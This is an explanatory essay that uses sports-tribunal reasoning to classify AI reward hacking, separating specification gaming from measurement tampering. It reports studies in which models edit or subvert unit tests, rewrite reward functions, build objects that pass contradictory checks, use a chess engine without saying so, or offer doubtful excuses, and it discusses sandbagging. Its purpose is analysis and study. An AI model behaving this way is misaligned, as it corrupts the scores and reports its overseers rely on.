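# Exploiting a scoring rule or corrupting the score: what the tests used by sports tribunals offer AI training

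## The cases to be told apart

In AI research, reward hacking means that an AI system gets a high score without doing what its developers meant the score to reward. The scoring may work as the developers built it but reward the wrong behaviour, or the system may have altered the test, what the test can detect, or the final score. Sports bodies have argued over a similar distinction for much longer. A competitor can gain by reading the rules closely, losing on purpose, taking money to fix one small event within a match, or bribing the referee, and tribunals treat these differently.

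### Four sporting cases and their judges

Ice hockey players used sticks with flat blades until someone found that a curved blade made shots faster and more accurate. It also made the game more dangerous. Players who curved their blades broke no rule, because nobody had anticipated curved blades, and the National Hockey League later limited the curve. The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses this example in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, alongside Formula One teams whose car designs follow the rulebook but subvert its intent.

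At the 2012 London Olympics, four women's doubles pairs in badminton deliberately served into the net and hit the shuttle wide. All four had already qualified for the quarter-finals, where a loss could bring them an easier opponent. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all eight players under a best-efforts rule, which obliges competitors to try to win. Tanking is the term for deliberately losing or underperforming to gain something later, in the competition or in a player draft.

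Spot-fixing is producing an agreed event within a match so that someone can bet on it. The Pakistani cricketer Mohammad Asif did this in 2010 by bowling deliberate no-balls against England, after an undercover reporter had offered the players' agent £140,000 for inside information to bet on. A no-ball is an illegal delivery, usually one where the bowler steps over a line, and it gives the batting side a run. A run or so hardly affects a five-day match, but anyone who knows when the no-ball is coming can bet on it.

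In the last and clearest case, UEFA, the governing body of European football, banned the Belgian club Anderlecht from its competitions for a season over the attempted bribery of a referee in the 1983–84 UEFA Cup.

Different people judge such conduct at different stages. During play, the referee or umpire rules on what is visible. An umpire can see that a bowler has overstepped but cannot know why. Afterwards, the governing body's disciplinary panel can examine phone records, betting patterns and witness evidence; the International Cricket Council's tribunal banned Asif for seven years, two of them suspended. Appeals often go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which left Asif's ban in place. CAS usually requires "comfortable satisfaction", a standard of proof between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts work separately, and an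 English court also convicted Asif. It matters which body decides. In the Anderlecht case, CAS held that UEFA's executive committee had no power to impose the exclusion, because only UEFA's judicial bodies could punish.

The Council of Europe's Macolin Convention, a treaty in force since 2019, defines manipulation as an intentional and improper alteration of a competition's result or course for undue advantage. Because it includes the word "course", the definition covers a prearranged no-ball that doesn't change the result, but it does not cover a curved stick.

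### How AI training raises the same problem

Much of AI training works by trial and error, through a method called reinforcement learning. The system acts, a scorer grades the act, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly graded behaviour becomes more likely. This cycle repeats, often a very large number of times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for moving the mug towards the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, first train them on huge amounts of text and then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and coding.

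The scoring rule turns what happened into points, a ranking or a reward, and the scorer is whatever applies that rule. In AI training, the scorer may be a program that checks answers, a human rater or a reward model, which is a second AI system that predicts what human raters would prefer. In sport, the scorer is the referee.

The scorer usually measures a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. Developers often have little choice but to use one. In the computer game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. That happens so rarely that an agent (a system that acts in an environment) would learn nothing if it were rewarded only for winning. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's points, which also come from killing monsters and collecting gold. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a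 2021 competition camped in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

In the best-known case of this kind, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The targets were real, and the game counted the hits correctly. This is specification gaming, in which the scorer works as built but the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing.

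In measurement tampering, by contrast, something alters the scorer, what the scorer sees or the recorded score, so the score no longer reflects what happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a coding model whose reward depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output. Such a model may force the tests to pass without doing the task. The paper also presents a toy version in which a short program puts a diamond in a vault and other code acts on the vault. Three checks then measure the greatest shine inside, the greatest hardness inside, and whether the printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions behind the other two checks, so all three come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

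### A term with a confused history

Anyone who reads about "reward hacking" has to find out which of these cases the writer meant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses the term for all of them. Its examples include a cleaning robot that makes messes in order to clean them up, a robot that closes its eyes because its reward depends on seeing no mess, and a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) keeps reward hacking as the general term and divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

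That division did not settle the vocabulary. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) used its title term broadly, for behaviour that meets the literal specification without the intended outcome, and counted reward tampering among its problems. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) used causal diagrams to study when an agent has a reason to tamper and expressly left gaming out, although three of its four authors had also worked on the 2020 article. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, roughly that optimising a proxy makes true performance worse. The NeurIPS conference lists their paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the 2022 preprint is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

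The surveys of 2026 have not settled the terminology. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or closely related terms. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, and distinguish cases with a flawed reward from cases where the environment has too few constraints. They call that boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and it differs from the boundary between gaming and tampering. For example, a simulated robot that uses a physics bug to slide along the ground is exploiting a faulty environment, but it has not interfered with the measurement of how far it went.

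A robot hand shows how much this affects classification. Human raters watched it on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploiting reward and score functions, while Wang and colleagues put camera-angle tricks in the same class as rewritten tests. Both classifications are defensible, because blocking the line of sight can be treated either as altering what the rater sees or as exploiting the camera's position.

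Writers also disagree about timing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what models learn to exploit during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for what they do afterwards. This distinction is fair, since a model in ordinary use normally receives no reward for its score, but most writers use "reward hacking" for both periods. The most workable usage is to make reward hacking the general term for both specification gaming and measurement tampering, and to separate those two by whether the score still reflects what happened.

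### Why the difference matters

The two problems need different repairs. If an agent games a reward model, its developers can make the reward model more accurate. If the agent bypasses or changes the reward model, greater accuracy does not help, and Leike and colleagues suggest securing the software, the hardware and the human feedback instead. Repairing one weakness can also leave another open. In a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then hit them again. After a patch closed that loophole, the agents broke the simulator, according to Dharna and colleagues.

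The two cases also support different conclusions about the system. The boat's circling is mostly evidence about CoastRunners, where the lagoon was worth more points than the finish and a competent learner discovered this. It is weak evidence about how the same agent would behave elsewhere. A model that edits its own tests has found and changed the checks on its work, which is a more worrying thing to have learned.

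There is little evidence on how far gaming a scoring rule leads to tampering with the score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, discusses a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in under 1 percent of cases, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training removed it completely. The review's objection is that such a series of environments may never arise naturally. On this evidence, a record of gaming makes tampering somewhat more likely but is far from proof of it.

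*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that treats cheating when little is at stake as a sign of trouble when much is. The report also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The lower frequency is good news, but it doesn't settle how to classify the remaining episodes.

### How far the comparison with sport goes

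No published work appears to apply the tests of sports tribunals to AI training, but several works make part of the comparison. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* likens specification gaming to the unsportsmanlike use of technicalities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward-hacking AI to a corporation that finds legal loopholes, and an AI that tampers with its reward to a corporation that sets out to influence the legal process. This analogy covers both exploiting a scoring rule and corrupting the score, but it provides no test for deciding doubtful cases.

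Schneier comes closest in *The Coming AI Hackers*, where he writes that "hacking is not cheating" but following the rules while subverting their intent. In *Book Bite*, a summary of his book *A Hacker's Mind*, he adds that governing bodies, tax authorities and courts decide which hacks become legal. His definition fits the curved stick and the boat well, but it does not fit everything AI researchers call reward hacking, because a model that overwrites a test it was told to leave alone is breaking the rules.

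The sporting terms do not correspond exactly to the AI ones either. Tanking lowers a score, so it is closer to sandbagging, a system's deliberate underperformance on a test, than to reward hacking, which raises a score. But the badminton players were also exploiting a tournament format that rewarded a loss, so their conduct resembles sandbagging in the match and specification gaming in the tournament as a whole.

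Spot-fixing fits even less well. Asif really did bowl no-balls, and they were recorded as no-balls, but the tribunal still treated them as corruption. The closest AI case is perhaps the robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up, which most researchers would call gaming. Manipulation in the Macolin sense also requires intent, which reward hacking does not. For example, the NetHack agents had no information that anyone objected to their camping.

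### The order of questions

Someone who has to judge a single episode, in sport or in AI training, can take the questions in this order:

1. What did the rules allow, and what was the score for?
2. Was the contestant trying?
3. Did the contestant produce part of the contest to order?
4. Did anyone interfere with the referee, the instrument or the record?
5. What was the aim of the act?
6. Does failure excuse it, and how sure must the judge be?
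7. What should change: the rule, the score or the contestant?

The question of effort comes early because a deliberately low score calls for a different inquiry from an inflated one. Events produced to order need a separate question because a check of the record may find nothing wrong. To decide whether there was interference, the judge must trace the causal path, the chain of causes by which an act changes the recorded score. The judge can infer an aim only after establishing what the act was, and with AI systems that inference is complicated by a dispute over whether models seek reward itself. Proof and remedy depend on the answers to all these questions.

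The rules come first because the act alone is often not enough to classify a case. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. One end is move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. The other end is a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face and flipped the block over when it should have stacked it. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

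In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess as a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a file that defined the model's own ability as its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five further runs. Five runs is a small sample, and the file may have served as a warning as much as a definition. Still, under the original wording it is hard to say which rule Astra broke by using the engine, although its failure to disclose that use is harder to excuse.

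## Establish what the rules allowed and what the score was for

Hoang's chess runs were hard to judge because "your ability" could mean two things. In a 1994 football match, everyone agreed on what the rules said, but the losing manager still felt cheated.

### An own goal that paid

Barbados met Grenada on 27 January 1994 in the last match of a three-team qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup. Only the group winner would advance. The organisers did not allow draws. If a match was tied after 90 minutes, the teams played extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted double.

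The double-goal rule had already affected the group standings. According to RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, a page in an archive of football statistics, Grenada had beaten Puerto Rico 1–0 in extra time, which counted as 2–0 in the table. Barbados had lost 1–0 to Puerto Rico. If Barbados now beat Grenada, all three teams would have one win each, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) would separate them. Grenada started the match at plus two and Barbados at minus one. A one-goal win for Barbados would leave Grenada on plus one and Barbados on zero, and Grenada would qualify, so Barbados needed to win by at least two goals.

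Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when Grenada scored. For a few minutes Barbados attacked without success. In the 87th minute, the defender Terry Sealey and the goalkeeper Horace Stoute passed the ball to each other until Sealey kicked it into his own net. At 2–2, Grenada's players realised that a goal at either end would send them through, since a win or a one-goal defeat was enough to qualify. Barbados spent the last three minutes defending both goals and held out. Trevor Thorne then scored in extra time for a 4–2 win.

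Rough arithmetic shows why the own goal was the best move. A team that scores twice in a typical match has about a 6 or 7 percent chance of scoring in any given three minutes. If Barbados, after levelling the match, had an 80 percent chance of stopping Grenada from scoring in either net before full time, and then an even chance of scoring first in extra time, it would qualify about 40 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but the gap is wide enough that large changes to them would not reverse the result. The fact-checking site Snopes also says Barbados chose the own goal because it realised it was unlikely to score again in the time left. The timing mattered too, because an own goal in the 60th minute would have given Grenada half an hour to score at either end.

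FIFA, football's world governing body, cleared Barbados because the team had broken no rule. Grenada's manager, James Clarkson, was angry at whoever wrote the rules, who he said "must be a candidate for a madhouse". Five qualifying matches that year ended with a goal that counted double, and the other four are not known for similar play. The rule seemed harmless until one particular set of standings made it exploitable, and the organisers dropped it after the tournament.

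At the 2012 London Olympics, the British cyclist Philip Hindes started badly in the team sprint and fell, and the rules gave his team a restart because the crash came early. Hindes told reporters that he had fallen on purpose and that the team had planned it, though he later denied this. The result stood, and Britain won gold. Barbados had used the goal rule openly and exactly as written, but the restart rule is meant for accidents, so Hindes's fall worked only if officials took it for one.

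### Text, custom and purpose

Philosophers of sport give three main answers to the question of what a game's rules permit. Formalists look to the written text. They hold that the rules define the game, so any move the rules allow is legitimate, and a competitor who deliberately breaks them has stopped playing the game and so cannot really win it.

Fred D'Agostino argued in *The Ethos of Games* (1981) that nobody plays by the written rules alone, because players and officials share an ethos, a set of unwritten conventions about how to apply the rules and which breaches to let pass. Basketball referees, for example, ignore much of the contact that the rulebook forbids. Conventions can also make a tactic acceptable when the rule makers didn't plan for it. In baseball, a batter who receives four pitches outside the hitting zone walks to first base, and pitchers sometimes throw wide on purpose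 to keep a dangerous batter from hitting. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, assume that the rule makers never intended this, but note that it now seems to be an accepted part of the game.

Interpretivists appeal to the purpose of the game, meaning the skills it exists to test and the principles that make best sense of its rules. In *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?* (1999), J. S. Russell discusses an 1887 baseball game in which a player who had just scored jostled the catcher so that a teammate could score as well. The rules forbade base runners to interfere with fielders, but a player who has crossed home plate is arguably no longer a base runner. The umpire refused to count the second run. A strict formalist would have to call that decision a mistake. Russell defends it because a game of batting and fielding makes little sense if players can wrestle the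 catcher once they have scored.

These views lead to different verdicts on the own goal. Formalism permits it. The ethos of football offered little guidance, because there was no settled convention for a situation nobody had seen. An appeal to purpose can support either side. Clarkson protested that a team is supposed to score against its opponents, but a team in a qualifying group is also supposed to try to qualify. The difficulty is partly that a sport has several purposes. Kendall and Lenten point out that administrators want entertainment, profit and growth, whereas an athlete mainly wants to win and may think it is the administrators' job to set the right incentives.

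Philosophers have argued longest over strategic fouls. A basketball team that is behind near the end will often foul on purpose, because the foul stops the clock and the team gets the ball back sooner, after the opponents' free throws. Warren Fraleigh argued against the practice in *Why the Good Foul Is Not Good* (1982). He held that competitors agree to a contest defined by its rules, that a deliberate foul seeks an advantage by means the agreement excludes, and that a penalty for the foul does not make it permitted. Robert Simon replied in *The Ethics of Strategic Fouling* (2005) that some penalties work as prices and others as punishments. When the penalty fairly compensates the other side, he argued, fouling and accepting the penalty can be a legitimate choice.

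Simon's test distinguishes between similar-looking fouls by whether the penalty fairly compensates the other team. Free throws are fair compensation for a midcourt foul in basketball. At the 2010 World Cup, Uruguay's Luis Suárez stopped a certain goal with his hands in the last minute of extra time against Ghana. The referee sent him off and awarded a penalty kick, but Ghana missed it and Uruguay won the shoot-out. The compensation fell short because a penalty kick is worth less than a certain goal. Formalism has trouble with such cases because the same rulebook forbids the foul and sets the penalty, and an appeal to ethos gives no grounds for criticising a practice that everyone accepts. Simon's approach discriminates better than either, but it requires somebody to decide what counts as fair compensation.

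In AI training, every penalty in a reward function is a price rather than a punishment, because it lowers the score for an act without forbidding it. Suppose the household robot loses one point for breaking a mug and gains two for finishing quickly. If breaking a mug lets it finish quickly, it gains a point overall, and training will favour breaking mugs. The developers may have meant "never break a mug", but the robot can't learn that from a one-point penalty. They have to raise the penalty until breaking a mug never improves the total score, make breakage impossible, or state the prohibition somewhere other than in the reward.

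### Players, triflers, cheats and spoilsports

Bernard Suits gave the best-known philosophical account of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The player accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

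Suits used this account to distinguish three kinds of people who fail to play properly. A trifler follows the rules without pursuing the goal, like someone who makes legal chess moves with no interest in checkmate. A cheat pursues the goal but ignores the rules. A spoilsport cares about neither. The Barbados team would count as proper players under this scheme, since they wanted to qualify and stayed within the rules. A team that tanks a match to help itself in the tournament is a trifler in that match, though it is playing the tournament seriously.

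Suits's scheme also helps to describe AI cases, as long as the judge specifies the goal. The CoastRunners boat was a trifler if the goal was racing, but a very keen player if the goal was collecting points. A coding model that rewrites a test after being told to leave it alone behaves like Suits's cheat. These labels describe only conduct. Suits's player accepts the rules for the sake of the game, and nothing in the boat's training required that attitude.

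His account also shows where sport and AI work differ. Golf is inefficient on purpose, so a shortcut destroys the activity. Most AI tasks exist for their results, so a robot that finds a faster way to put away the mug has done the job better. An unexpected method is therefore much weaker evidence of a breach in AI training than in sport. The restrictions that matter either protect the result, such as a rule against breaking the mug, or keep the score informative, such as a rule against tampering with the tests.

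### How tribunals choose

Tribunals start from the text. The Macolin Convention's definition of manipulation requires an "improper" alteration of a competition. Under paragraph 53 of the Convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2014), conduct is improper if it infringes existing legislation or the regulations of the competition or organisation concerned. The drafters say the report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is the best guide to what they meant.

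Whether the definition covers Sealey's own goal depends on the word "undue". Sealey deliberately changed the course of the match to gain an advantage, and the Council of Europe report expressly counts advancing in a competition as one. But an advantage is "undue" only when it comes from an improper act, and no regulation forbade the own goal. Even a best-efforts rule like badminton's might not have covered it, since Barbados wanted to win the match.

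Sports regulations can prohibit conduct they don't mention, because they often include general clauses about integrity. In a case that reached CAS in 2009, UEFA had punished the Macedonian club Pobeda and its president after unusually heavy betting on two Champions League matches. UEFA's applicable rules did not mention match-fixing, but the panel held that fixing a match was cheating and breached the rules' duties of loyalty, integrity and sportsmanship. The president received a life ban and the club an eight-year ban.

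The *Pobeda* decision is easy to accept because nobody in football could have believed that fixing a match was allowed. Panels have been more careful in other cases. One held that conduct contrary to the spirit of sport was not enough to sustain a ban on the skier Vanessa Vanakorn. In another case, Albania's football association punished the club Skënderbeu without showing that the club's players were involved, and the association's ethics committee argued that it could act as a legislator where the regulations fell short. The CAS panel disagreed because a disciplinary rule has to state with reasonable certainty what makes someone liable.

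CAS also distinguishes between applying the rules of play and judging conduct. Foster (2005), in *Lex Sportiva and Lex Ludica*, uses "lex ludica" for a sport's internal law, which includes its formal rules and its sporting spirit. CAS normally leaves the rules of play to match officials. At the 1996 Olympics it declined to decide whether a boxer's punch had landed below the belt, because the referee and ring judges were better placed to know. It kept the power to intervene if an official had acted arbitrarily or with malicious intent.

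Sometimes a panel lets fairness override a rule whose meaning is plain. Sweden fielded an ineligible player in the ice hockey tournament at the 1998 Nagano Olympics. The rules required it to forfeit two matches, but the federation left the standings alone because the forfeits would have rearranged the knockout stage for everyone. The Czech team, which the ineligible player had not affected, asked CAS to enforce the rule. The panel refused and called the Czech position "offensive to the Olympic ideal of fair play". It added that it would have ruled differently if either of the teams that lost to Sweden had complained. Foster calls this crude justice. It is also hard to predict, as rulings usually are when a panel puts a rule's purpose above its text.

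### Why almost every score leaves a gap

Mathematical results on reward functions and on tournaments suggest that few scores always agree with their purpose, so a judge probably cannot avoid these difficulties by insisting on one that does.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares two reward functions by how they rank policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

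J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if they rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the others. Cleaning only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

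If the proxy also gives 1 point for the bedroom, the problem disappears. The proxy then leaves out only the kitchen, which is worth 1. If two sets of rooms have different proxy scores, the scores differ by at least 1, so counting the kitchen can make their true values equal but can't reverse their order. Small changes bring the problem back. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for every room, while the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, with the kitchen worth the most. The attic and bedroom together then score 2 and the kitchen alone scores 1, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

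This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learning systems can also vary the probability of each action, which leaves almost no safe proxies. If the available policies include even a small region in which all these probabilities can vary freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and when two linear functions do not rise in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The same is true if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible, because those policies also form such a region.

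The original paper proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added the missing condition that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on a single line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies, because a proxy that does not tie them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking, with nothing useful in between. The 2026 paper also covers agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment. In that case the reward may be right while the simulated physics is wrong, and the guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart.

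The definition may be too strict, as the paper that proposed it acknowledges, because it counts any disagreement between proxy and true reward, including ones that no training run would ever find. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and earn nothing for it, but that hardly makes the reward dangerous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to worse true results than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars rewarded for average speed. Average speed is a sensible proxy for traffic flow until the cars learn to block the on-ramps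 so that fewer vehicles join the road. Someone judging an episode can use the base policy to ask whether ordinary, unambitious behaviour would have served the purpose better.

Tournament designers call a format strategy-proof if no team can gain by losing. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) credits Dagaev and Sonin with the first academic paper on teams that are strictly better off losing. Dagaev and Sonin proved that systems combining leagues and knockout cups are usually not strategy-proof when a team cannot use two prizes at once. Suppose the top league teams and the cup winner qualify for a European competition, and the cup runner-up gets the cup place if the winner also qualifies through the league. If the runner-up plays the cup winner on the last day of the league season, it may need to lose so that the winner finishes high enough in the league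 to free the cup place.

Other formats have the same weakness. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020) reports an impossibility theorem by Pauly for championships fed by two separate qualifying tournaments. It also shows that traditional seeding, which relies on outside measures of a team's strength, generally gives some team a reason to lose, though this problem has a straightforward fix. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017) compares this research with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that every fair voting rule with more than two options sometimes rewards insincere votes.

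Like hackability, strategy-proofness is all or nothing, so a format can fail it because of a situation that almost never arises. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) estimated how likely such a situation was in the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup, and found that a few extra restrictions on the draw would essentially solve the problem. AI developers could likewise estimate how likely training is to find a gap, which matters more than whether one exists.

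Gaps are so common that finding one doesn't show that the contestant broke a rule or that the designer was careless. A judge still needs a statement of what was allowed that is independent of the score.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the specification and the score openly conflict. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. A specification might require a function to return 2 for some input, while the altered test expects 3. They either replaced the correct test or kept it and added one that contradicted it. The models had instructions to follow the specification, so a pass meant that the model had departed from it, and the pass rate on these tasks is the cheating rate.

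The researchers then compared four wordings of the instructions on 103 short programming problems with contradictory tests. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to implement the specification and pass all tests, and the next left out the request to pass them. A third asked it to point out flawed tests and said that correct code mattered more than passing them. The strictest told it to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, and not to shape the code to pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time under the two looser wordings. Under the strictest, o3's rate fell to 33 percent, and GPT-5's, which had reached 92 percent, fell to 1 percent. The wording made no significant difference to the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks.

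The loosest wording is a poor basis for a charge of cheating, because its instructions conflict and a model that tailors its code to the tests has obeyed one of them. The second wording mentions only the specification, which formally removes that excuse, yet the rates stayed high. But a model that receives repeated reports of failed tests still has some reason to think that passing matters. Much of what was recorded as cheating under the looser wordings may be models guessing whether to follow the specification or the tests.

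Clearer instructions helped far less on 349 larger tasks, in which a model had to repair real software spread over many files. GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the tasks with contradictory tests under strict instructions, compared with 66 percent under looser ones. Part of the reason was that the instructions told the model to stop, but the set-up kept returning failed attempts for another try. A rule is easier to follow, and a breach harder to excuse, when the contestant has a permitted way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

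Models with similar cheating rates could also cheat in different ways. On these larger tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which every version of the instructions forbade in capital letters. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 left the tests alone and wrote a type of object that counts as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. A formalist who looked only at the ban on editing tests would convict only the models that edited them, but someone who considered what the tests were for would also convict GPT-5.

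Arguments from purpose can be abused, though. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified code that matched a faulty test by citing "backward compatibility", the practice of keeping old features working. A second AI model checking the work for cheating accepted this justification, even though the task was to move away from the old feature. It is unclear whether Opus made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

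These models all date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The measurement also depends on the altered tests being impossible to pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues checked this for the larger tasks and discarded up to 8.8 percent of the alterations, but they had no standard solutions for checking the shorter problems.

### Judging without a rulebook

Athletes accept a rulebook before they compete, but an AI task often has only a prompt, a scoring program and its developers' intentions. One could therefore object that in AI training there is no answer to what the rules allowed, and that a judge who calls an exploit a breach is inventing the rule afterwards.

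The objection is right for some systems. The CoastRunners agent received only a reward, so it had no rule to break. Its developers could still say that the score was meant to reward finishing the race. That is enough to conclude that the score failed, but not that the agent committed misconduct.

Language models usually receive instructions, which can serve as the written rules. *Pobeda* suggests a workable limit for conduct the instructions don't cover. A judge can rely on an unwritten norm if no competent person in the field would think the conduct was allowed. Few programmers asked to fix a bug would think they were allowed to make every comparison come out true, but many might think they could use a chess engine that someone had left in the folder. If informed people would disagree, the judge should treat the rule as missing and not punish the conduct, even if the result was far from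 what the developers wanted.

Developers can also write the rules themselves before a run, recording what the score is meant to measure, which methods are prohibited, what takes priority if the tests and the instructions conflict, and how the system can report that a task is impossible. The judge should apply the version of the rules that the system received, because a prohibition added after an exploit doesn't show what was allowed at the time.

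A misleading score and a broken rule can each occur without the other. Barbados broke no rule, but its result did not show what a two-goal win is supposed to show. A coding model told to leave all tests alone might correct a test that is wrong. It would have broken a rule, even though the software would work and the score would be accurate.

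## Check whether the contestant was trying

At the 2012 Olympics, the Chinese badminton world champions Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang lost 21–14, 21–11 to a South Korean pair. The umpire counted the points correctly and nobody altered the record. But the result gave almost no evidence of which pair was better, because both pairs wanted to lose.

A result measures ability only if both sides try to win. A judge who checks only the scorer and the record will therefore miss tanking.

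### Two matches at Wembley

Sixteen women's doubles pairs played in four groups of four, and the top two in each group went on to the quarter-finals. The organisers had set the knockout bracket in advance. The winner of Group A would play the runner-up of Group C, B's winner would play D's runner-up, C's winner would play A's runner-up, and D's winner would play B's runner-up (Slate, 2012). The winners of the first two quarter-finals would meet in a semi-final.

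This would have caused little trouble if the favourites had won their groups. But on the morning of 31 July, a Danish pair beat Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, who were ranked second in the world. The Badminton World Federation (BWF) match report *London 2012* (2012) calls it their first defeat of the year by a pair from outside China. Tian and Zhao finished second in Group D, which put them on course to meet the winner of Group A in the semi-final.

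Wang and Yu played Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na that evening to decide first place in Group A. Both pairs had already qualified. East Idaho News' *Olympic Badminton Players Disqualified Over Match Throwing* explains that the loser would avoid Tian and Zhao until the final, and that a defeat for Wang and Yu would also keep open China's chance of winning both gold and silver. The Koreans saw that their opponents were trying to lose and did the same. No rally in the first game lasted more than four shots.

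The Chinese defeat gave the pairs in Group C a reason to lose as well. Whoever won the group would now face Wang and Yu in the quarter-final, so the Indonesians Greysia Polii and Meiliana Jauhari would do better by losing. The motive of their opponents, another South Korean pair, Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung, is less clear. They too seem to have wanted to avoid Wang and Yu. GISME, a research institute at Georgetown University, says they wanted to avoid the other Korean pair, but under the bracket that Slate describes, the loser would have met that pair in the next round. The referee showed a black card, which disqualifies players, but withdrew it when coaches and officials protested. The Koreans won in three games.

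The next morning, BWF charged all eight players under its code of conduct with "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and with conduct "clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport". Its disciplinary committee heard the cases and disqualified all four pairs. The Chinese did not appeal, and the Indonesians withdrew their appeal. BWF reports that the chair of the appeals committee rejected the two Korean appeals under a clause covering cases already concluded by the sanction imposed. The quarter-finals went ahead the same day.

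The pairs that had finished third and fourth in Groups A and C took the empty places. Alex Bruce and Michelle Li of Canada had lost all three group matches but reached the semi-finals. The Russian pair won bronze, and Tian and Zhao won gold.

The federation decided that punishing the coaches was "not legally feasible", according to the Washington Examiner's *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012). It amended the code so that it could punish coaches in future. South Korea banned its four players and two coaches for life, then cut the bans on appeal to six months for the players and two years for the coaches. The longer bans for the coaches make sense if the players were following a team plan.

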